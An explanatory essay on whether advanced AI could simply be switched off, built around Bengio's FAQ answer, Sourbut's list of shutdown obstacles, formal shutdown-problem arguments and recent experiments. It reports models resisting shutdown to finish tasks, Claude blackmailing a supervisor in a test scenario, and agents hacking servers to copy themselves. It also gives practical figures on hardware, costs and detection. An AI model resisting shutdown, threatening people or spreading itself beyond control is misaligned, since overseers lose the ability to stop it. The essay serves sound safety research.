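# Bengio's answer to "we can just unplug the AI"

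## The objection and what Bengio replied

On 24 June 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published a blog post, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, about how advanced AI could do enormous harm. Bengio teaches at the Université de Montréal and shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. Question 15 of his post reads: "If we realize it is dangerous, we can just unplug the AI!" The off-switch objection, as it may be called, is that advanced AI is no grave danger because people can switch it off once it misbehaves.

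In a two-sentence answer, Bengio writes that it would be great if we could just unplug the AI, but many factors would make that difficult. These could come from the AI's design, a self-preservation goal, or the incentives of the humans involved. He then refers the reader to a list of such factors by the AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut.

The post is a dialogue in which a sceptic who sees no cause for worry asks 22 questions and someone who is worried answers them. Bengio says he wrote it partly to sort out the arguments for himself, since he would "really like to be convinced that we need not worry". Some of the sceptic's questions run to a full paragraph, but the off-switch objection, Question 15, is a single sentence. The sceptic does not return to it after the answer, so the post presents the objection in a very short and weak form.

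Bengio has in mind an AI more capable than the chatbots of 2023. It would outperform humans on a vast array of tasks, including strategy, persuasion and hacking, and would threaten humanity if it had the wrong goals. He did not think ChatGPT was dangerous yet, and his 95% confidence interval for the arrival of superhuman AI was 5 to 20 years.

An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps towards a goal, for example by running code or using websites. Bengio's example is Auto-GPT, a program that wraps around ChatGPT and lets it act on the internet without a human approving each step. A trained model consists of a file of numbers called weights, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model. "Unplugging the AI" can therefore mean stopping one machine or stopping every machine that runs a copy. An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that differ from what its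 developers or users intended. In an earlier post, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio imagines people asking an AI to fix climate change. The AI designs a deadly virus because the instructions were not clear enough about what counts as harm.

### The objection at its strongest

The objection starts from something true. A model does nothing unless computers run it, and computers need electricity, in this case a great deal of it: Bengio puts a cluster of 10,000 graphics processors, the kind that trained the leading language models of the time, at around a million watts. An installation like that has an address, and someone can cut its supply. Nor does the objection require that people never build a dangerous system. It requires only that they can undo the mistake, and for that four things must hold:

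- People notice the danger in time.
- Those with access to the machines agree to act.
- They can reach all the machines on which the AI runs.
- The AI does not prevent the shutdown.

LeCun has defended versions of this view for years. In 2019, when he worked at Facebook, he and Tony Zador wrote an essay for *Scientific American* arguing that intelligence does not by itself bring a drive to dominate. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the public argument that followed on Facebook. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that even a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has reason to disable anyone who might switch it off, and LeCun gave five replies.

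Once the robot has brought the coffee, he wrote, its self-preservation instinct disappears: "You can turn it off." He argued that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms, and that competent designers would also keep a way to add terms later, when unforeseen bad behaviour appeared. He added that physics limits even the cleverest machine, whose size and needs leave it vulnerable to physical attack. Finally, he argued that a second machine built only to neutralise the rogue one would win every time, given similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones.

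LeCun says "You can turn it off" only about a robot that has finished its job. Elliot Olds, another participant in the thread, had raised the harder case of an AI whose goal is to make as much money as possible on the stock market, a job that never finishes. The replies about safeguards and adjustable objectives are about building a machine that nobody will need to unplug. The off-switch objection rests on the point about physical attack, which holds as long as the machine is somewhere people can attack.

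Two exchanges in the same thread bear on Bengio's later answer. Zador, who thought killing humans a poor strategy for a robot, suggested that a truly omnipotent one could instead put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things to avoid. LeCun cited Facebook's decision to stop maximising clicks as a case of people correcting a bad objective. Russell drew the opposite lesson, arguing that Facebook had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system in the first place. He added that "we cannot switch it off" because the system belongs to a corporation in pursuit of profit, a reason that does not depend on the machine being clever.

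Bengio summed up the debate as a question of whether people can handle misalignment. He was not sure they could, but thought it reasonable to expect that they would be able to in future. He wrote that LeCun and Zador were perhaps content with a 99.9% probability of success, while Russell was not, because the survival of humanity was at stake. He also worried that a single foolish or greedy person might release a dangerous AI, and later in the thread he added that more powerful systems leave people less warning and less time to react. He did not expect such machines soon, but in the later FAQ he writes that ChatGPT and GPT-4 led him to shorten his estimate from 20–100 years to 5–20 years.

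LeCun's view did not change. At a press event in Paris on 13 June 2023, he said of advanced AI, "It's still going to run on a data center somewhere with an off switch", and added, "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, *Fortune*). Eleven days later, Bengio quoted the second remark, without naming LeCun, as Question 14 of the FAQ. Questions 14 and 15 together cover the same points as LeCun's two remarks.

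In an interview with the Canadian outlet The Hub, before a public debate against Bengio on 22 June 2023, LeCun said he expected engineers to start with systems considerably less intelligent than humans. They would keep these systems in a sandbox, a closed test environment where "we can run the program or turn it off", and then make them smarter step by step. This is a better argument than the bare remark about data centers because it explains why people would notice trouble while it was still small. It holds only if progress is gradual and the weaker systems show the same faults as the stronger ones.

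Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, LeCun's partner in that debate, made a different argument. She told The Hub that present systems "have no agency of their own" and do not want anything. If that remained true, no AI would ever try to stop a person from turning it off. But she was speaking of the systems of 2023 and declined to guess about the far future.

The argument persists. In May 2026, Yann LeCun called fears of extinction "extremely destructive" and wrong, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). That September, the American radio host Kim Komando rebutted the off-switch argument in a column titled *"We'll just unplug it" isn't a plan* (Komando, 2026).

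### Bengio's reply and Sourbut's list

Bengio names three sources of difficulty. The first, design, covers much ordinary engineering, since companies want services that keep running when a machine fails. It also covers people who would deliberately build an AI to survive. In his answer to Question 13, on why an AI should have a survival instinct, Bengio asks how anyone could be sure that nobody will program one in.

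Self-preservation may also arise without anyone building it in. It is then instrumental, meaning that the AI avoids shutdown because staying on helps it achieve some other goal. Bengio told The Hub that this holds for almost any goal, because "If you want to achieve anything, you need to survive 'til then." The same FAQ answer describes a way to avoid this, which is to build AI systems that answer questions truthfully and have no goals or plans in the world. He adds that nobody yet knows how to achieve this reliably.

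People who profit from an AI system or rely on it may resist its shutdown for reasons unrelated to the system's own goals.

Sourbut drew up his list after officials at the British foreign ministry asked him whether one could just unplug an AI that became too dangerous. He sets the question of motive aside and describes six properties that make any system hard to shut down, whether or not it "wants" to stay on. Set against the four conditions, they look like this:

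| Property | How it obstructs unplugging | Condition at risk | In Bengio's answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | The system gains power faster than people can react | Noticing in time | Yes |
| Imperceptibility | People fail to see the gain in power, or the harmful aim | Noticing in time | Yes |
| Robustness | Spare machines and copies keep running when one fails | Reaching all the machines | Yes |
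| Dependence | Shutdown hurts people who rely on the system, and some oppose it | Agreeing to act | Yes |
| Defence | Weapons, hacking, propaganda or legal protection deter or defeat an attempt | No prevention by the AI | No |
| Expansion | The system copies itself or grows, so there is more to find and stop | Reaching all the machines | Yes, as self-replication |

Bengio has no separate heading for defence, but he covers part of it under self-replication, where he mentions that computer viruses and bioweapons can spread, as can the AI itself. Sourbut does not claim that the list is complete. He notes that the properties come in degrees and that enough of any one can make a system very hard to unplug.

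Sourbut also notes that developers have commercial reasons to build robust systems, to make fast progress and to let customers become dependent. Their reasons for pursuing imperceptibility, defence and expansion are more mixed, and he expects those properties mostly to arrive later, with AI that understands its own situation. A bank that cannot operate without a system will hesitate to switch it off even if the system has no goals, so a sceptic who rejects all talk of machines with survival goals, as Mitchell did, has answered only part of the case.

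Question 11 of the FAQ discusses air gapping, which means keeping a computer off all outside networks, as a way to stop an AI from getting out of reach. Bengio accepts that it may be one useful measure among several. But operators must still talk to the AI, and it may influence them. Companies also make money by deploying their systems widely, and by June 2023 hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT. An air gap also fails if someone steals or leaks the weights, or if other developers do not use one. These are mostly objections to the idea that everyone *will* isolate dangerous systems. A laboratory that did so, and kept its weights secure, would be much better able to shut its AI down than one that did not.

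### The copying scenario

In the best-known scenario of a failed unplugging, an AI on the internet copies itself to other computers before anyone can stop it. In his answer to Question 15, Bengio mentions self-replication and notes that software is very easily copied, but he does not describe this scenario. He had brought up self-replication earlier, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, as an advantage in learning, because many copies of an AI can pool their experience.

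A month after the FAQ, Bengio combined these points in testimony for a subcommittee of the US Senate. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) supposes a superhuman AI with excellent hacking skills, internet access and a bank account. He asks whether it would be impossible for this AI to break into other computers and replicate itself in many places "to minimize the risk of being shut down". He asks similar questions about earning money by fraud, paying people for tasks and designing weapons. Elsewhere in the testimony, he explains the motive by saying that an AI may conclude that to achieve the goal people gave it, "it must not be turned off".

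Bengio asks for a guarantee that an AI could not escape, without claiming that it would, and observes that such guarantees are hard to give if the AI has superhuman ability. It is fair to ask this of anyone who calls the off switch sufficient. But his argument gives little indication of how likely an escape is, and a reader who doubts the premise about hacking skill has no reason to accept the rest.

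In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, Bengio (2024) describes how an AI bent on survival might proceed. It would gain by copying itself across the internet, which would make it hard for humans to turn off, and by influencing people through persuasion, threats or cyberattacks. It would aim to eliminate humans only once it depended on them less, for instance because robots could do its manufacturing. Bengio thereby concedes a point to LeCun, since until that last stage the copies still run on hardware that people build, power and repair, and the AI's physical needs remain a weakness even after it has spread.

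Bengio returned to the scenario at the 2026 Davos meeting, in an interview for the World Economic Forum's podcast Radio Davos. If AI systems could use their growing skill in cybersecurity to copy themselves across many computers, he said, "We could not just pull the plug". This claim is stronger than anything in Question 15, where unplugging is only difficult, but it applies only if the copying has already succeeded.

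### What follows if unplugging is difficult

The off-switch objection works only if all four conditions hold at once. To show that the off switch fails in some case, a critic needs to show only that one condition fails in that case, and need not dispute the other three. If each condition had a 90% chance of holding, for example, and the four were independent, the chance of all four holding would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%. But the conditions are connected (people who notice early have fewer machines to reach), so the true figure could well be higher.

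Bengio's reply has limited force because "difficult to unplug" is a weaker claim than "cannot be unplugged". People do difficult things when enough is at stake, and Bengio himself called in December 2025 for readiness to pull the plug. His reply counts against the view that an off switch makes advanced AI safe, but it is consistent with the more modest view that the ability to switch an AI off is a real defence which people can strengthen or neglect.

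Nor does the failure of the off switch amount to a catastrophe. The FAQ contains a formula that makes this plain. Bengio asks his readers to estimate four probabilities. P(A) is the chance that within ten years people will know how to build superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford. Given that, P(B) is the chance that someone deliberately instructs such an AI to do something catastrophic, and P(C) the chance that someone's instructions make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. P(D) is the chance that existing defences then protect us. The approximate risk is

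P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × [1 − P(D)].

The middle bracket is the chance that at least one of the two kinds of bad instruction occurs, if they are independent. The off switch affects the risk only through P(D), which also covers every other defence. Someone who thinks AI is safe because of the off switch alone must put P(D) very close to 1. In his answer to Question 15, Bengio gives reasons not to, but he does not say how far below 1 it is. If P(A) and the middle bracket were both 0.5, a P(D) of 0.99 would give a risk of 0.25%, and a P(D) of 0.5 would give 12.5%. Both values of P(D) are compatible with the statement that unplugging would be difficult.

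## Would an AI try to avoid being switched off?

To resist shutdown, an AI must anticipate it, have a reason to prevent it and have a way to do so. Bengio's claim about instrumental self-preservation is about why an AI would have such a reason. Russell's coffee robot is the simplest example.

Suppose a robot values delivering coffee at 1 and cares about nothing else. There is a 0.1 chance that someone switches it off on the way. The robot can disable the switch first, which takes time and effort worth 0.02. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.90. If it disables the switch, it will certainly deliver the coffee and gets 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. A robot that picks the option with the higher expected value disables the switch, and it does so whenever the chance of a shutdown is greater than the value lost by preventing one. In Russell's version, in the *Debate on Instrumental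 Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the robot loses nothing by preventing a shutdown, so any chance of one is enough.

This result depends on the robot valuing nothing but coffee. Suppose it also counts interfering with people who want to stop it as a loss of 0.1. Disabling the switch now yields 0.88, which is less than 0.90, so the robot leaves it alone. This is the kind of safeguard LeCun said competent designers would add. But a fixed penalty fails if the task is valuable enough. If the task is worth 100 and the other numbers stay the same, disabling the switch yields 99.88 and leaving it alone yields 90, so the robot disables it.

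LeCun also argued that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones. His evidence was that orangutans, which are not social animals, do not try to dominate. He may be right about animals, but in the calculation the subgoal is as strong as the loss it prevents. The robot would give up to 0.1 to protect a coffee and up to 10 to protect a task worth 100.

### An AI that is unsure what people want

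The coffee robot example assumes that the robot is certain of its goal, so a person who can switch it off can only get in its way. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) drops that assumption. Russell is one of the paper's four authors, and Bengio wrote in the 2019 thread that he liked this approach.

Their robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, bypassing the human, propose the action and wait, which lets the human switch it off, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. A rational human allows the action if its value is positive and presses the switch if the value is negative.

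Suppose the robot thinks its plan is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the robot waits for a human who always judges correctly, it keeps the chance of +10 and avoids the −20, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching itself off, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. Waiting helps because the human's choice carries information about the plan. If the switch went off at random, the robot would gain nothing by leaving it working.

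People make mistakes, though. If the human gives the wrong answer at a rate *e*, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.2 × *e* × 20 = 8 − 12*e*.

Waiting is worth more than the 4 the robot gets by acting at once only while *e* is below 1/3. A robot that expects the human to err more often than that will act without waiting, because it expects that to be better for the human. A more confident robot is also less willing to wait. If it puts the chance that its plan is good at 0.99, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so it defers only to someone who errs less than about 2% of the time.

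Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a milder model of human error, in which people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake, but they find the same trade-off. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. An AI far more capable than its operators might have similar grounds for ignoring them. The game also assumes that the robot is trying to serve the human, which may be untrue of a misaligned AI.

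### Thorstad's critique and Thornley's theorem

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) finds two gaps in the self-preservation argument as support for fears of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. First, an AI may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and something that helps with one goal may hurt the others. Second, the argument must hold in the particular situations where the AI's continuing to run would be catastrophic. A catastrophe would itself defeat many goals, such as running a profitable shop, which requires customers.

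A defender can fill both gaps by assuming that the AI gives human welfare too little weight, or none. Thorstad replies, correctly, that this is a strong assumption and that the argument from self-preservation does not support it. Bengio's example of the AI that designs a virus to fix the climate relies on the same assumption. The case for that assumption has to rest on how hard it is to give an AI the goals one intends.

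The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, has a more general argument, which does not depend on any particular goal. He considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. His first theorem is that an agent which prefers the outcome where the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent the pressing, and one which prefers the opposite outcome will try to cause it. The theorem holds for any agent that meets six conditions:

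- Its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- If it prefers A to B, it prefers a higher chance of A and a lower chance of B.
- If it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- It does not care how probability is divided between outcomes it ranks equally.
- It does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.

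An agent that broke the second or third condition would hardly be useful. Thornley requires only that the agent act as if it had goals, as a chess program acts as if it wanted checkmate. Mitchell's remark that AI systems do not want anything therefore does not refute the theorem.

Thornley's second theorem suggests that it is difficult for a useful agent to have no preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed. Take an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts and prefers more of them to fewer, whether its run is short or long. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent can rank any two outcomes consistently, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of these pairs, and in the other 30 it has a reason to care how long it runs. A third theorem shows that, under similar conditions, an agent patient enough to prefer 101 facts tomorrow to 50 today will give up the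 50 to avoid a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101.

Thorstad objects that nobody in this setting has asked the agent to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. Likewise, an agent may generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when someone asks. A request is evidence that something is wrong, especially if the person can say how serious the danger is. An agent that cares about human wishes also will not be indifferent to defying an order, so it breaks the sixth condition.

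The two robots described earlier show how much an AI's response to being told to stop depends on what it values. Suppose the human in the off-switch game, who errs 10% of the time, tells the robot to stop. The probability that the plan is bad rises from 0.2 to about 0.69 and the plan's expected value falls from 4 to about −10.8, so the robot prefers to stop. The coffee robot learns from the same request only that a shutdown is likely. If its estimate of that probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.10 and disabling it is still worth 0.98, so the request strengthens its incentive to resist.

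Thornley had already answered part of the objection in his 2024 paper. Developers could train an agent to dislike tampering with the button, but there are many ways to keep people from pressing it, including misleading arguments, promises and threats. The agent might learn to avoid only the methods it encountered in training. The aversion might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually attractive opportunity, as in the coffee example with a task worth 100. Thorstad responds that developers need this specific aversion only if the agent is already disposed to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop. He writes that his dog does not always obey him, but "he will not eat me". But people have bred dogs for thousands of years to live with them, and it is an open question how well training can make an AI similarly suited to life with people.

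Another theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023), bears on that question. As Thorstad explains it, they assume that an AI is equally likely to learn any goal that would have produced the right behaviour in training. In a new situation, only a few of those goals favour shutdown, because there are many ways to carry on and only one way to stop. Thorstad rejects the assumption because AI systems apply lessons from training to new cases. A model that would not steal a garden snake, for example, is unlikely to steal an albino one. This objection seems correct, but it leaves open how reliably AI systems do this.

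Researchers have also tried to build agents that do not care how long they run. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), Thornley among them, who trained agents in small grid games to collect coins without favouring longer games over shorter ones. The training worked in those games. But such an agent will pass up a longer game even when it could collect far more coins there. A company choosing between this agent and a more productive one has a commercial reason to choose the more productive one despite the risk.

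### Tests in which the model knows of the shutdown

Researchers have also tested the premise on language models. In most of these experiments, they told the model about the shutdown, so the experiments are weaker tests of whether an AI would anticipate one without being told.

The best-known experiment, whose main results Thorstad gives, is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026). They asked 13 models to solve a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user instructed the models to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the user added that the models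 should comply even if it interfered with the task. It fell to 2% only when the user said that shutdown had priority over everything else.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda ran a similar experiment in 2025, reported in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even saving work first. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of 1,000 runs with the original instructions and in 84% when they added a warning to allow the shutdown. When they stated that shutdown took precedence over all other instructions and explained how to comply, the rate rose to 100%. It remained at 100% when they told the model that it would be deleted and replaced by a newer one. The clarified instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, across 500 runs of each.

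In another test, the experimenters asked for shutdown only after the model had finished the maths, and all three models complied every time. LeCun predicted this of a robot that has delivered its coffee, but Russell's argument predicts it too, since a finished task gives no reason to stay on. Google DeepMind's results are good evidence against a drive to survive for its own sake, but much weaker evidence against instrumental self-preservation, which means avoiding shutdown in order to finish a task. Schlatter and colleagues make the same connection in their title, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*.

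In the comments under the Google DeepMind post, a critic argued that the models had recognised shutdown as an obstacle to their task, the reasoning that worries people, and that explicit instructions had merely outweighed it. One of the investigators answered that following instructions and protecting one particular task explain everything in the data. He or she said a general tendency towards self-preservation might exist, but this experiment gives no evidence of it. The critic saw no need for a separate general tendency, because a more capable AI would find the same reasoning useful for more tasks. Both can be right about the experiment, but they disagree about whether models will still follow clear instructions when tasks are longer and the models more capable.

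It is also unclear how far the models treated the threat as real. In 89% of the runs where Gemini failed to comply despite the warning, its written reasoning mentioned that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. In February 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, showed a language model that controlled a physical robot resisting shutdown. In simulated trials, explicit instructions to allow shutdown made the behaviour less common but did not end it.

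### Tests in which the model has to infer it

Anthropic's 2025 blackmail scenario comes closer to what the premise requires. Thorstad recounts that the experimenters gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and that he was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Nobody had told it to expect a shutdown or asked it to accept one.

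Anthropic has since looked for the cause. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mostly blame gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat and hardly covered situations where the model could act through software tools. They think Claude took the scenario for the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters often do in fiction. Misconduct was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If this explanation is right, the model was partly imitating self-preservation rather than working out that it needed to survive, though this would make little difference to the person being threatened.

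Attempts to fix the behaviour are directly relevant to the dispute between Thorstad and Thornley. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas. Across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included ethical reasons for the good behaviour, it fell to about 3%. Training the model to advise users facing ethical dilemmas worked equally well with a small fraction of the data, even though those examples looked nothing like the tests.

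The Jerusalem Post reports that, in Anthropic's results, Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer blackmail anyone in this scenario. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the test. But Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training, as we would expect if Thornley's worry about narrow aversions is right. The later models did well without such training, which supports Thorstad's view that good behaviour can carry over to new cases.

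AIs may resist shutdown for more than instrumental reasons. Fortune (2026) reported that University of California researchers found models acting to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be reproducing human patterns of protecting others, or might be generally averse to harming other agents.

### The evidence from 2026

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* and rated the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality of the evidence and is not an estimate of how likely self-preservation is. None of the studies scored high on whether its results would carry over to real use, and the review covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

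A newer experiment partly addresses the complaint about artificial settings. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), among them Thornley, inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work, including real sessions with software developers. They tested seven models with six kinds of request, such as a plain order to stop or news of an emergency elsewhere, across 63,000 trials. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from an authorised operator.

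Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another (Terminal-Bench 2) and 1.4% in the developer sessions. Biyani and colleagues also ran the two sets of programming tasks without the signature check. In a further test, they hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models read during their work, where the right response was to carry on. The results for Terminal-Bench 2 were:

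| Model | Failed to comply, signature check available | Failed to comply, no signature check | Stopped by a fake request (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Much of what looks like resistance is therefore reasonable doubt about who is asking, since an agent that stops for anyone is easy to sabotage. Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the unsigned requests to stop, but none of the requests it could verify. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored a request, but it also stopped for most of the fake ones.

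Doubt about whether the request was genuine does not explain every case. In the developer sessions, 60.8% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and received confirmation. The most common reason the models gave there, at 25.8%, was that the task came first. In one programming task, Kimi K3 confirmed that a request was genuine but still asked for a delay because it had not yet submitted its finished work, a small-scale version of the coffee robot's reasoning. The reasons models give may not be what caused their behaviour, and in many of the programming trials they gave none.

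These low rates support Thorstad's expectation that a clear request changes an agent's behaviour, although none of the requests warned of a catastrophe. But a rate of 1% is not small for a system that runs millions of times a day. The experiment also measures whether a model obeys a request, not whether people can stop it. In 77% of the failures in trials without a signature check, the model simply kept working. An operator who notices this can end the program from outside, as long as no copy is running somewhere else.

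## Could it spread beyond reach?

An AI's weights are a file, and Bengio notes that software is easy to copy. Copies can arise in three ways: the company that operates the AI runs it in several places at once, people steal or publish the weights, or the AI copies itself. Only the last requires an AI that acts to avoid shutdown.

### Copies that people make

Companies already run their models on many machines. Claude and ChatGPT each run across several data centres, according to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026). Sourbut explains in *Can't we just unplug it?* that companies do this because software engineers treat a "single point of failure" as a serious defect and plan for someone cutting power to some of their machines. Anyone who wants to stop the whole service has to find and deal with every machine.

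Stopping an AI is easy for its operator, which knows where its machines are and can stop the software without touching the power, but harder for anyone else. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) mention two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. They call cutting power from the grid "at best a weak backstop". If a company will not stop its AI, they think the realistic route is a court order.

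Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer can stop offering the download but cannot recall or shut down the copies people already have. Theft of the weights has the same result on a smaller scale. If such a model later proves dangerous, nobody has a list of the machines that run it. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio worried that cheaper hardware and open-source models would let any hacker give a model harmful instructions.

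"Just unplug it" fails for open-weight models regardless of the AI's goals. Many of the people running a dangerous model would presumably switch it off if warned, but one person who refuses can keep it running.

### What a copy needs in order to run

A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, if each parameter is stored in one byte. A connection of 1 gigabit per second can send that in 8,000 seconds, about 2.2 hours. To run at a useful speed, the model must fit into the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI calculations. If each accelerator has 80 gigabytes of memory, the weights alone need at least 13 of them (1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5).

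Copying therefore takes few resources, but running the copy requires data-centre hardware that someone owns and can switch off. This supports LeCun's point about physical vulnerability. However, 13 accelerators are much easier to overlook than the 10,000 processors in the training cluster Bengio described. A copy that is not running can do nothing, but it needs only an ordinary disk, it survives any power cut, and someone can start it later.

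An AI trying to copy itself would have to obtain its weights, find hardware, pay for it or steal access to it, and avoid detection. Obtaining the weights is hard if the developer guards them well, and trivial if they are on a public website. Hardware is probably the bottleneck. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) think the main difficulty outside the laboratory would be finding internet-accessible servers with suitable accelerators and weaknesses the AI can exploit. Only a small fraction of servers on the internet have such accelerators.

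The AI could rent hardware instead. Air and colleagues put the price of two 80-gigabyte accelerators at $5 to $8 an hour. At that rate, 13 accelerators would cost about $33 to $52 an hour, or roughly $285,000 to $455,000 a year. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines a kind of AI that would earn enough to pay such bills and could move between providers, so that no single company or government could easily shut it down. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that current models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. A human accomplice could pass them for the AI.

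CNAS's *Sovereign Agents*, a report from an American think tank, calls such systems "The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control". Every rented machine has an owner who can turn it off, so the headline of Euronews' story about the report, *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026), goes too far if it means that no switch would work. But there may be many owners in many countries, and the AI keeps running if one of them does not know what the machine is doing or does not care.

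Copying leaves detectable traces, such as very large file transfers and unusual activity on accelerators, but Air and colleagues point out that both are also routine at AI companies. In their tests, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while the typical organisation takes 10 days to detect an intrusion. If every copy made another each hour, there would be more than a million after 20 hours, but the AI would run out of vulnerable machines long before that. The supply of hardware therefore limits its spread more than the speed of copying does. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), on how outsiders might detect an AI that has escaped control, suggests that early attempts may be obvious but that a more capable AI might slow down and disguise its activity as legitimate.

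Smaller models also need less hardware. The largest open-weight model that Air and colleagues tested has 122 billion parameters and runs on two accelerators. It takes up about 119 gigabytes, which a 1-gigabit connection can send in about 16 minutes. Another, with 27 billion parameters, runs on one accelerator at $1 to $2 an hour and is small enough for a top consumer graphics card. An AI that moved to a smaller model to hide would usually lose some of the ability that made it dangerous, but this loss shrinks as small models improve.

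### Tests of self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, divided self-replication into four parts in its 2025 benchmark RepliBench: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, installing them on new hardware and persisting there. RepliBench reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of 20 families of tasks. This standard is lenient, since a model that succeeds in 7% of independent tries meets it. The benchmark also scores the tasks separately, so no model had to complete the whole sequence.

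Researchers at Fudan University tested whether a model could make a working copy of itself. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), two models did so in more than half of the trials. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) found in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that 11 of 32 AI systems could. One model with 32 billion parameters succeeded 70% of the time. But the experimenters gave the AI direct access to the machine that would hold the copy. It did not have to break in, rent anything or hide, which are the hard parts of a real escape.

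Air and colleagues, at Palisade Research, added the break-in. They gave each agent a prompt telling it to hack a particular server and install a complete AI model there, and counted a success when the copy answered requests. They published these results in May 2026:

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
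| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

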